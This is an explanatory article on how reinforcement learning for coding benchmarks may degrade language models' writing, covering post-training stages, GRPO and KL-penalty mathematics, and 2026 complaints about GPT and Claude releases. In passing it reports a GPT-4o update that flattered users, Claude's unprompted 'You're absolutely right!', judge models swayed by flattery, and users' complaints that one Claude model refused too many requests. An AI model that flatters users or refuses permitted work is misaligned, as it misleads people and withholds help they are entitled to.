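# Why training AI models to do well on coding benchmarks can make their writing worse

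## How a model is trained after pretraining, and where writing style comes from

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, they train the network to predict a very large body of text, most of it from the web. This produces a base model. In post-training, which covers all later training, they turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions, drafts letters and fixes software. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit RL because a program can score the attempts.

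In 2026, users complained that some new models wrote worse prose than their predecessors, although the new models were better at programming. People at OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, linked the decline to an emphasis on technical work. Judging that explanation requires knowing what is scored during post-training and what those scores change in the model.

### From base model to assistant

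A base model continues text. Lambert's (2025) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar of 2009, much as a scraped web page might. The Allen Institute for AI post-trained the same base model to make Tülu 3 405B, which answered in two sentences with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

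The institute published its recipe, so one can follow the model through each stage. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. It used about a million examples, most of them written by other AI systems such as GPT-4o. The model predicts the next token, as in pretraining, but is scored only on how well it matches the example answer, token by token, so it learns to write answers rather than questions. This teaches it the format of a conversation. It presumably picks up the style of the examples too, so if they tend to open with a compliment, the model will as well.

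The next stage was preference tuning, which used about a million pairs of answers with the better one in each pair marked. The Tülu team used direct preference optimization, a method that raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Lambert shows how the 70-billion-parameter version answered a question about what reinforcement learning from human feedback is, before and after this stage. The earlier answer is four paragraphs of continuous prose. The later one has similar information but is much longer, with numbered points, bold labels and bulleted lists of applications. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify.

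The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts, such as mathematics problems. The model wrote its own answers and received a reward only when a check verified that the answer was correct (*Tulu 3*, 2024). It had no example answers to imitate, and nobody compared different phrasings of an answer.

Other developers arrange these stages differently. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes separate RL stages for reasoning, following instructions, coding and agent work (tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps). *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that three of its models received SFT after RL. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, developers who train on automatically checked tasks often skip preference tuning. This could affect the model's prose, because preference tuning is the stage at which somebody judges how an answer reads. However, these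 developers usually start from a model that already follows instructions, so it may still reflect some earlier judgements about style.

DeepSeek's R1, the model that made RL on checkable answers popular, used about 147,000 hours of processor time for RL, or about 5% of the 2.8 million hours used for pretraining. Lambert reports that this share has grown a lot since. He also notes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Outsiders therefore have to rely on open recipes and what staff disclose to infer how ChatGPT and Claude are trained.

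### Two ways to score an answer

Suppose a software library returns the wrong date in leap years. The model receives the code and a bug report, and it edits the files. A program then runs unit tests, which are short checks that each call a piece of the code and compare the result with the expected one. The model gets a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, which is called a verifiable reward. Two patches that pass get the same reward, even if the note with one is clear and the note with the other is unreadable.

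No such program exists for a letter asking a landlord to mend a boiler, so developers show people two drafts, record which one they prefer, and repeat this over many prompts (about 33,000 for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose approach others followed). They then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Only the difference between scores is meaningful, and for two letters it gives the probability that a person would prefer the first. Developers can then score letters that no human has read. Tone and clarity affect the score to the extent that they influenced people's choices, and so do those people's biases. Lambert notes that human preference has repeatedly correlated with length, so much that some automatic evaluations now correct for it.

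Developers have sound technical reasons, unrelated to prose, to prefer the tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training prompts all allowed an unambiguous check. It says the developers wanted to avoid a reward model whose noise could dominate the training signal. *What Broke & Why* adds that a model used as a judge can be vulnerable to flattery and tricks.

### What happens during reinforcement learning

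The policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time, and some answers are more probable than others. A rollout is one complete answer or, for a coding agent, one working session, including its commands, edits and closing message.

For each prompt, the trainer usually samples several rollouts and compares their scores. A rollout's advantage is how much better or worse it did than the others. If one of four attempts at the leap-year bug passes the tests, that attempt has a large positive advantage and the update makes it more likely. The three failures have smaller negative advantages and become less likely. If all four pass or all four fail, no attempt did better than the others, so the comparison can't guide the update. Rufus-Air's developers discarded such groups in their agent stages. *ExecCritic* (2026)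 trained a model to write tests for reported bugs. When RL began from the untuned model, whole groups scored zero and the reward stayed low and erratic, but it rose steadily when RL began from an SFT checkpoint (a saved copy of the model).

RL can therefore only strengthen what the model already does at least sometimes. *What Broke & Why* makes this point about skills, and it should also hold for wording. A phrase that becomes common during RL must have appeared in some rollouts first.

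The KL penalty limits how far RL can change the model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually add the penalty to keep the model being trained close to a reference model, often the copy saved before RL began. A weight, written β, sets the strength of the penalty. A high β keeps the model close to the reference, including in its writing style, while a low β lets it change more to increase reward. The penalty applies to any departure from the reference, so it restrains improvements in prose as much as declines.

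### Training tasks and benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed method of scoring. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of problems from real software projects, and Terminal-Bench tests agents on work at a computer's command line. Laboratories normally train models on similar tasks, such as bugs from other projects, again with tests, and keep the benchmark itself for measurement, because they would learn little from the score if the model had practised on the same questions.

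Training for a benchmark is not always easy to separate from training the skill it measures. GSM8K and MATH, two mathematics benchmarks, come with their own training sets, and practising on those is different from reaching the same score through general mathematics. Benchmark items also get into training data by accident. When the Tülu 3 team searched for shared runs of words, it found that popular open training sets overlapped with MATH and with HumanEval, a coding benchmark. Lambert points out that outsiders cannot know which public sets a given company trained on.

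Benchmarks also influence the final model through selection. Post-training yields many checkpoints from runs with different settings, and the team keeps whichever does best on its chosen evaluations. If those include a lot of code and no prose, a version that writes badly can win. The winning margin may also be partly luck. The developers of Olmo 3, another open model, found that most of their scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points even when the evaluation set-up stayed the same. Bad writing may still be noticed, though. Lambert says that post-training evaluation also depends heavily on human judgement, and companies can serve two versions to users and compare how they respond.

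### What counts as writing style

Much of writing style consists of features a reader can check: sentence length, word choice, punctuation, the order of an explanation, and how much it assumes the reader knows. *SCAR* (2024), a study of training data for SFT, similarly lists function words, tone, sentence structure, punctuation and layout as features of style that are mostly independent of meaning.

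Software can count some of these. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) looks for constructions such as object relative clauses ("the file that the script deleted") and nouns used as verbs ("to footnote a claim"), and reports that they are more frequent in the output of many models than in human reference texts. Problems with order and assumed knowledge are harder to count and usually take a reader to notice, and they can occur even when every sentence is grammatical and true. A user writing on slhck.info (2026) complained that Claude put old data before the context needed to understand it, and wrote its text as a refutation of something it had never explained.

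Style and correctness are separate measurements. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured both in Spanish legal answers, using a readability index on which higher scores mean easier text. On simple questions, human experts' answers averaged 52.5 and the models' averaged 42.8, so the models were harder to read. Denser answers seemed more often correct before controlling for length. With that control, the correlation between readability and correctness across models was −0.31 (p = 0.27), which is compatible with chance, though this kind of comparison could miss a modest relation.

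Technical explanation and fiction should also be considered separately, because readers want instructions to define terms before using them but may enjoy a story that withholds information. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared a base version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its instruction-tuned version and found that the difference in style clearly depended on genre. A model could get worse at explaining a program while its stories stayed the same, or the reverse.

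The evidence suggests that a model's writing style has several sources. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave base models and their post-trained counterparts the same opening text, held length constant, and concluded that post-training moves output away from ordinary human writing. But base models don't write just like humans either. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) checked 24 features in 13 models, including base models, and found that on average about 20 of the 24 differed from human usage by more than 10%.

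Post-training can also remove a writing habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared essays that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B each wrote on ten topics. The base model used four em dashes in about 8,000 words, and the tuned model used none in about 9,000. Headings, lists and similar formatting marks fell from 28 to 5. These counts are tiny and come from one small model, so they show that suppression is possible but give little evidence of how common it is.

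Some changes in style involve no training. Developers place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's conversation. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.7 verbose, so it changed the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to shorten the model's responses. A user who notices different prose after an update cannot tell from the prose alone whether the model or its instructions changed.

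### Three claims about the decline

Complaints about worsening prose tend to run together three claims, and more than one could be true of the same model.

One possible explanation is that the developers neglected writing because they put their effort elsewhere. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said roughly this about GPT-5.2, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. Neglect alone wouldn't change the writing in any particular direction. The writing might stay the same while coding improves, or it might drift because nobody chose between versions based on how well they wrote. If neglect is the whole explanation, developers should be able to fix the writing by working on it again, without changing the coding training.

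A stronger claim is that coding rewards changed the prose. Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, gave an account of this kind in September 2026, which the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 工程师解释为何 Claude 写作变差*. He said that later models had trained more on mathematics, code and writing technical explanations for other AI models, and so learnt a dense style that suits those models better than people. If so, more such training would need more deliberate reward for readable explanations to offset it. Kernion is well placed to know, but the news report contains no measurements. A direct test would train two copies of one checkpoint, only one of them with coding rewards, and compare their prose on the same prompts.

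The remaining possibility is that readers' standards rose. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions habituation, the tendency to notice flaws in something that once seemed magical, as one theory of why users thought Claude had declined. Those complaints were about Claude's performance in general, so applying the theory to its prose goes beyond the article. A fairly easy test is to show readers unlabelled answers from the old and new models to the same prompts. If only their standards have risen, they should not prefer the old answers.

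## Model releases whose writing was said to have worsened

Most of the complaints in 2026 were about OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the Claude models that followed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In both cases, someone at the company agreed that the writing had got worse and gave a reason. People outside the companies noticed a decline too, but public measurements are scarcer and mostly count punctuation or compare whole answers, so the size of the decline is less clear.

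### GPT-5.2

At a town hall for developers in January 2026, someone raised feedback with Altman that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. He replied, "I think we just screwed that up," Search Engine Journal reported. He said OpenAI had decided, for good reason, to put most of its effort on GPT-5.2 into reasoning, coding and engineering. The company had limited bandwidth, he said, and "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". He hoped that later GPT-5 versions would write much better than GPT-4.5 had.

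An executive has little to gain from admitting a fault like this, so the statement is good evidence that OpenAI thought the prose was worse. It also supports the view that neglect was the cause. Whether "bandwidth" meant staff time, computing power or the number of experiments a team could run, writing got less of it than it needed. Altman did not say that rewards for coding had changed how the model wrote. He also seems not to have seen a lasting conflict between coding and writing, since he added that even models built mainly for coding should write well.

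Users who compared GPT-5.2 with GPT-4.5 were holding it to a high standard. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.5 for natural conversation and help with writing when it introduced the model in February 2025, while its announcement of GPT-5.2 concentrated on spreadsheets, presentations, tool use and code. GPT-5.2 could therefore write worse than GPT-4.5 without writing worse than GPT-5.1, the version just before it. The GPT-5.2 announcement also claimed an improvement in technical writing for GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster variant.

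Reviewers also disagreed about what was wrong. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, cites the data scientist Mehul Gupta, who found a "flatter tone" and weaker translation. Gupta also complained that the model forgot earlier details in long documents and misread cross-references in contracts, which are failures of reading rather than writing. Flat prose is also a different fault from unwieldy prose, though neglecting writing could produce either.

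### Claude after Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Opus 5 on 24 July, according to *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026). Not everyone thought Opus 4.7 was a worse writer. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, the newsletter author thezvi called it "a joy to talk to in many ways" and used it daily, though he thought it went on at unnecessary length. According to Maier, users who disliked Opus 4.7 complained mainly that it was worse in general and refused too many requests. Within a week of Opus 5's release, users made a complaint more closely related to writing, that it buried answers in explanation.

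Kernion gave his account on 23 September, the day after Anthropic released Opus 5.5. According to IT之家, he was explaining why Opus 4.6 had been the last Anthropic model to write really well. He attributed Claude's odd style, which users call "Claudeish", mainly to practice in writing for other AI models rather than to mathematics and code. He said later models had adapted to the psychology of language models.

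He compared this to autistic people who talk only with one another and develop a way of speaking that works well within the group but confuses outsiders. A language model has far more working memory than a person and picks up subtler cues, so text that suits it can seem too densely packed with information to a human reader.

Suppose one model writes a note about a bug, and a second model uses the note to fix the bug. The second model has the code and the error log in its input, so a note such as "revert the tz shim, see run 4" may be enough. If the trainer rewards the first model whenever the fix works, the first model earns nothing extra for explaining what the shim is. A person who receives the same note has to find that out separately.

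Kernion's account differs from the theory that coding tests make prose worse because they ignore it. In his account, some of the training did reward explanations, but for how well they worked for another model. He said that some rewards favour text that models understand and others favour text that people understand. He called the problem hard, but said Anthropic had found a better balance in Opus 5.5. He had not been so satisfied with a model's writing since Opus 4.6, though he did not claim that Opus 5.5 wrote better than Opus 4.6.

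Anthropic presumably changed many other things between April and September, so the timing alone can't confirm his theory. The theory also fits some complaints better than others. The user on slhck.info found that Claude gave data before the context needed to understand it, as if writing for a reader who already had that context. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, the blogger cmart (2026) objected instead to short, punchy sentences and showy details. One of the quoted examples opens with a two-word question and answers it in three words, like an advertisement. There is no obvious reason why training a model to explain code to another model would favour this style. The blogger wondered whether millions of human preference judgements had produced it, but doubted that readers like it, so Claude may have had at least two bad habits with separate origins.

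The strongest public version of the coding theory comes from Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups. *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026) reproduces its appeal for founders who want to build models that write better. In it, Jared Friedman writes that the rewards that make models good at code "actively flatten voice and style". He gives no evidence, and the appeal advertises a market opportunity. His description also fits poorly with Kernion's, because Claude's voice was distinctive enough for users to give it a name.

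Opus 5.5 is some evidence against a fixed trade-off between code and prose. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the model is easier to understand than earlier models, puts key information earlier and follows writing instructions more closely. In one early test, it audited and repaired a 200,000-line codebase in less than three hours, while Opus 5 had needed more than 20. A developer at the legal software company Clio said that its code comments were "short and useful instead of long and prose-heavy". These claims come from Anthropic and its early testers. If they are accurate, Opus 5.5 improved at both coding and writing, which is consistent with Kernion's theory as long as Anthropic also rewarded readable explanations. Outsiders could not distinguish this from Anthropic having neglected writing and then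 paid attention to it again.

OpenAI has documented a different regression much more fully. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests many small training changes separately before combining them into one updated model, and that the choice and relative weights of reward signals shape the model's behaviour. With so many changes in each release, outsiders can't tell from the release alone which one altered the prose. The document also says that experienced staff try each candidate before launch and judge how it feels to use. If GPT-5.2 went through the same process, somebody probably noticed its writing, and OpenAI may have decided that the gains elsewhere were worth it.

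### What changed on the page in Opus 5.5

Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote on the answers. It also analyses the style of those answers. Playtech's *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente* reports Arena's results for answers collected in August and September 2026 with the models' extended reasoning mode switched on. The article draws on a report by the news site BleepingComputer. Of the 12 style features Arena tracked, 10 moved in the direction it considers an improvement.

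| Average in Arena's sample | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.10 | 1.64 |
| Words per sentence | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Words per answer | 453 | 481 |

Answers from Opus 5 contained about seven em dashes on average, compared with about 0.4 for Opus 5.5. This drop is too large to be a matter of readers' perceptions, so the writing did change, but it is harder to say whether it became clearer.

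The shorter sentences may be largely due to punctuation. Per 1,000 words, Opus 5 wrote about 82 sentences and Opus 5.5 about 100, a rise of roughly 17, while em dashes and semicolons together fell by about 19. Replacing dashes and semicolons with full stops could therefore account for nearly all of the difference in sentence length. Opus 5.5 probably changed more than that, since Playtech also reports a simpler vocabulary. But the averages don't show whether the model explains things in a better order or defines more of its terms.

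Long sentences do not seem to have been the problem with Opus 5 either, since twelve words is already short for a sentence. Prose with sentences that short can still be dense if each one refers to something the reader has not met. The increase in total length, about 6% or 28 words, could be good or bad depending on whether the extra words define a term or pad an answer for a user who only wanted a date.

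Em dashes are also a poor guide to whether people like a model's writing. In a test reported in May 2026 in *Which AI Models Are Addicted to Em Dashes?*, Mike Chambers gave five conversational prompts to 27 models and counted the em dashes in their responses. Claude models from version 4.5 onwards used 10 to 13 per 1,000 words. That group presumably included Opus 4.6, whose writing Kernion praised. If so, Opus 4.6 used em dashes nearly as often as Opus 5 did. The test used very few prompts, and they were not Arena's, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable.

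A model can also replace one punctuation mark with another. For *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*, the programmer lalitm searched a database of his own coding sessions and found that Opus 5 wrote double hyphens in code comments where earlier models had written em dashes. In one session, Fable, another Claude model, had put 11 em dashes in comments before he switched to Opus 5 and changed nothing else. Counting only the em dashes in comments would have shown a large improvement in Opus 5, even though its answers on Arena had about seven em dashes each.

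The evidence for the Fable line consists of testers' impressions. Every, a 30-person company that tests new models on its own work, wrote that Fable 5.1 explained what it was doing in plain language and lacked the quirks of Fable 5. Anthropic later said that testers found Fable 5.2 clearer than its predecessors. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, repeats this claim from the launch material. Anthropic was evidently paying attention to clarity by the autumn, as one would expect whether it had earlier neglected writing or rewarded the wrong kind.

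### GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026, ten months after Altman promised better writing. It came in two versions, Astra for difficult projects and the cheaper Sol for everyday work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra's writing as more direct and specific, with less filler, and says that its documents "read less like AI". It says that Sol writes clearly and naturally.

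Users disagreed about Astra's writing. thezvi collected reactions to the model and judged them mostly negative, though many of the objections concerned its judgement rather than its prose. The team at Every called it "a real step back for writing", and none of them loved the model. But one user thought Astra wrote much more clearly than the leading Claude models, and two others praised its explanations or found it readable. All these people chose to comment, so their views don't show what most users thought. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with", though he may not have been referring to their writing.

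OpenAI gives developers a more specific warning, that on longer tasks the model can carry abbreviations, jargon and shorthand from its reasoning, or from other agents, into its final answer. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the company suggests telling the model to write a self-contained answer for somebody who has not followed the progress updates. For emails and documents, OpenAI suggests reminding the model that outside readers probably know less about the user's situation and need the background.

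This is similar to what Kernion described at a rival company, where people were shown text suited to a model. The cause could be different, however. A language model tends to reuse words from its input, and after an hour of work that input is full of the model's own shorthand. Even a model that had never been rewarded for writing to other models might then use that shorthand with users. Coding could therefore worsen the prose that users see simply because coding sessions are long, and the same model might write well when asked a single question.

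### How later Claude models fared in blind votes

In August 2026, later Claude models scored level with Opus 4.6 in Arena's preference votes. If the later models' writing had collapsed, one would expect voters to prefer Opus 4.6. Voters did not know which model had written each answer, so neither a model's reputation nor nostalgia for an older one could affect the result.

The votes don't measure writing quality separately, though. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula will probably choose the answer with the working formula, even if the other one reads better. The later models were stronger at technical work, and that alone should have put them ahead. A tie might therefore mean that worse writing cancelled out the gain in correctness, or that most visitors ask questions on which neither difference matters much.

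Arena's visitors may also miss the problem because they typically read two answers to a question they have just written, so they already know the context. Somebody who returns to a coding agent's report after leaving it to work for hours has much less context, and the complaints about undefined terms and missing background apply most to these reports. The tie is fair evidence against a general collapse in the readability of Claude's answers, but weaker evidence about technical reports, where Kernion's theory predicts the most damage.

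### Whether readers became harder to please

Users who say that a model has got worse are often comparing its current answers with their memory of earlier ones. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tried to keep the model constant and see whether people's judgements changed. They used public voting records from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters could prefer either of two answers, call a tie, or say that both were bad.

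The researchers kept 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that had not changed, either because the developer had published a dated, fixed version or because the model's weights were public. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share over the whole period was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly. The share rose in all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

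Suppose a voter compares two answers and rejects both when even the better one falls below the lowest quality the voter will accept. If that threshold rises, the voter will reject more pairs even though the models are the same. Closer scrutiny has a similar effect, because a voter who notices more flaws perceives lower quality. Neither change needs to affect which of the two answers is better.

The data largely fit this. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13), while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. In 2023, though, the stronger model's share fell at first, when the site had few votes on a small set of early models, and settled around the end of the year.

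Chen and colleagues checked whether the rise came from people asking harder questions or from the site attracting more critical voters. The rise was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts with a single exchange, and the trend within individual voters was 1.90 points a month. Newcomers also arrived with higher standards than earlier newcomers had, judging by their first recorded vote. The records identify voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people sharing a connection. This slightly weakens the comparison within voters but doesn't affect the rise on unchanged models.

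Across the whole site, an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Voters still called both answers bad about as often at the end of that period (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

An effect of this size could explain many of the complaints. At 1.71 points a month, voters would reject an unchanged model about ten more times per hundred votes after six months. A user who was pleased with a model in February might be dissatisfied with an equally good one in August. However, nobody has shown that the rate held into 2026, and the voters were judging whole answers, not just the prose.

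Rising standards also can't easily explain why someone would prefer an older model's writing to a newer one's. The people who asked Altman about GPT-5.2 were comparing it with GPT-4.5, and some of them may have had access to both. Kernion compared Opus 5.5 with Opus 4.6. Such comparisons can still be wrong if people are judging one of the models from memory. But higher standards would have made Opus 4.6 look worse too, and Kernion still treated it as the level to reach.

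### Tired of the same phrases

An OpenAI employee has argued that readers tire of familiar mannerisms. This differs from a rise in standards because the cause is repetition, not quality. A phrase that reads well at first may become irritating by the hundredth time, and a popular model repeats the same phrases to millions of people. A heavy user would come to dislike the model's prose even though no single answer had got worse.

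*Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) describes what usually happens when Claude Code overuses a phrase. A user notices it, somebody files a bug report, a website starts to track it, it appears on a mug, and the next model no longer uses it. The best-known case dates from July 2025, when Claude Code asked whether it should delete some code. The user typed "Yes please" and it replied, "You're absolutely right!", although the user had asserted nothing. A single odd reply would probably not have become famous, so users must have seen the phrase often.

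If the complaints are largely due to overfamiliarity, readers should briefly like a new model's prose more, while its mannerisms are still fresh. Praise in the first week after any release, including Opus 5.5, would then be weak evidence that the writing had improved. People who use a model all day should also dislike its prose more than occasional users do, which could explain why programmers complained even though Arena's votes were tied.

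Some mannerisms do become more common, though. Fogarty cites an analysis by the company Parse, which gave the same 1,500 prompts to four ChatGPT models and found that the number of answers containing "I'd" had increased greatly over time. OpenAI's audit of its models' references to goblins also examined the output rather than readers' reactions to it. A reader who complains about such a phrase may be tired of it and also right that the model uses it more.

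Overfamiliarity is a weaker explanation for complaints that the prose is hard to follow. Undefined abbreviations are as hard to understand on the first reading as on the hundredth, and so are the difficult sentence structures that the psycholinguists Clark, Martin and Mahowald counted in model output. Researchers could test the explanation without relying on anyone's taste by giving technical explanations by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 to people who seldom use either model, then asking them comprehension questions. If these readers understood both models equally well, overfamiliarity would become a more likely explanation of the complaints. If they understood less of what Opus 5 wrote, that would show its explanations had become harder to follow for some reason other than overfamiliarity.

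## Why a reward for passing tests leaves style uncontrolled

Reinforcement learning changes the probability of every word in a rollout, including words the tests don't cover. The model's prose can therefore shift even though the reward doesn't depend on it. The direction of the shift depends partly on which style happens to appear alongside working code and partly on chance.

### One update, step by step

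A popular algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used for R1. Once a program has scored the group of rollouts for a prompt, the trainer works out the advantage of rollout i from its reward r_i:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

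The update then makes the tokens in each rollout more or less probable according to that rollout's advantage. A rule called clipping limits how much an update can gain by changing any one token's probability.

When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the advantages for passing and failing depend only on p, the share of the group that passes. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives an advantage of √((1−p)/p) for each pass and −√(p/(1−p)) for each fail. If one attempt in four passes, it gets about +1.73 and the three failures get about −0.58 each. If half the attempts pass, the advantages are +1 and −1. Each pass or fail therefore counts for more the rarer that result is in the group.

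Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. Suppose one rollout contains a corrected line of code, the comment "fix tz" above it and a two-paragraph closing message. If the tests pass in a group where half the attempts do, every token in the line, the comment and the message gets an advantage of +1. Only the line made the tests pass, because Python ignores comments and the tests don't check the message. But the tests return a single number for the whole rollout, so the trainer has no basis for dividing the credit.

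DeepSeekMath also tests scoring each step of the reasoning with a trained model, which gives tokens in different steps different advantages. But any remark within a step still gets the same advantage as the working around it.

### When terse answers happen to pass

Suppose the trainer samples eight attempts at the leap-year bug and four pass. Four of the eight have clipped notes and undefined abbreviations, and the other four have explanations in plain prose.

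| | Passes (+1 each) | Fails (−1 each) | Net advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Plain | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Suppose the model settles on a style at the start of each rollout, and one number in the network sets the odds that it chooses the terse style. Before clipping and any adjustment for length, the update to that number is proportional to the sum of the terse rollouts' advantages. Here the sum is +2, so the model becomes more likely to write tersely the next time it sees this prompt.

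The result doesn't show that terse answers work better. If style had no connection with passing, terse answers would still come out at least this far ahead by luck in about 24% of groups with four terse answers and four passes. Plain answers would do so in another 24%, and the two styles would tie in the remaining 51%.

Over many groups, these accidental pushes mostly cancel out. Their net effect grows roughly with the square root of the number of groups, while the effect of a consistent push grows in proportion to the number. Trainers also average over many prompts at once. In a long run, luck should therefore matter less than even a small real difference in pass rates. But when luck does change the style, no reward corrects the change.

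Drift can also become hard to reverse. If all eight answers are terse, their advantages sum to zero, so training on that group neither encourages nor discourages terseness. A model that almost always writes tersely seldom produces a plain answer for comparison, so training has few chances to restore plain prose.

Some evidence suggests that training can strengthen a habit even when the rewards carry no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of faulty reward signals, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the score of a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One proposed explanation is that clipping favoured code-style reasoning, which the model already tended to use. If clipping stops rewarding relative increases beyond 20%, the incentive to raise a token's probability from 2% ends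 at 2.4%, whereas a token at 85% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit.

Other researchers dispute this. Some think the model had seen the benchmark in training, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of their text. Others calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains. Whatever the cause, the gains from random rewards depend heavily on the starting model, since Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse.

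### Styles that follow success

Style can also correlate with success without contributing to it. A model might write a short closing message when its patch is right, because there is little to say, and a long one when it is unsure. Short messages would then accompany passing patches in nearly every group.

This alone gives no steady push towards terse messages. Once the model has written the patch, the test result no longer depends on the message, so every message that could follow gets the same advantage. The update makes whichever message the model wrote more likely, but averaged over all the messages it might have written, these changes cancel out. The net of +2 in the example was a real push only because the model chose its style before it wrote the patch.

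Terse messages become more common overall in this case because correct patches become more common, but the way the model writes after a correct patch stays the same on average.

A reward for passing tests can consistently favor a writing style only if the style appears early enough to affect the work. Terse notes, for instance, might help the model keep track of a long task or finish before it reaches its token limit. By this reasoning, coding rewards should shape the text a model writes while it works more consistently than its final report. This would fit OpenAI's warning that GPT-6.2 can carry shorthand from its reasoning into its final answer, though OpenAI doesn't say in the warning where the shorthand came from.

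### How a KL penalty limits the change

Without a KL penalty, the only objective is to maximise expected reward. If several answers tie for the best score, any mixture of them is equally good, so a model that gives only terse passing answers scores as well as one that gives only plain ones. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that maximising reward alone is a flawed objective for language models because nothing in it preserves the variety of the original model's output. They cite studies of translation, story generation, dialogue and code generation in which this objective reduced fluency and variety.

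The KL penalty adds a reason to stay close to the reference model. For a fixed prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and let π_ref(y) be the probability under the reference model. Training now maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where both sums run over all possible answers. The probabilities must add up to 1, and a constant λ enforces this. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

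r(y) − β[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the best policy:

π_best(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues use this result, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same short derivation.

With a pass/fail reward, the formula multiplies the probability of each passing answer by exp(1/β)/Z and that of each failing answer by 1/Z. If one passing answer was twice as probable as another before RL, it still is afterwards, whatever their styles. But the overall share of a style can still change, because it is multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) within that style, divided by Z.

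Suppose 30% of the reference model's answers are terse and the rest are plain, and that 60% of the terse answers and 50% of the plain ones pass. Let β be 0.1, so that exp(1/β) is about 22,026. The average multiplier is then about 13,216 for terse answers (0.6 × 22,026 + 0.4) and 11,014 for plain ones (0.5 × 22,026 + 0.5). The ratio of terse to plain answers grows by a factor of 1.2, and the terse share rises from 30% to about 34%.

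Counting answers gives the same figure. Of 100 answers from the reference model, 18 are terse and pass, and 35 are plain and pass. Training removes almost all the failures, so terse answers make up 18 of the remaining 53.

For the same reason, the exact value of β has little effect on the share. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001 leaves the share at 34%, because almost no failures remain at 0.1. Raising β to 1 would limit the share to 32%, but then only about 75% of the answers would pass. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also has little effect here. Mroueh's formula for the best policy under GRPO implies that this division roughly halves β when about half the answers pass, which again leaves the share at 34%.

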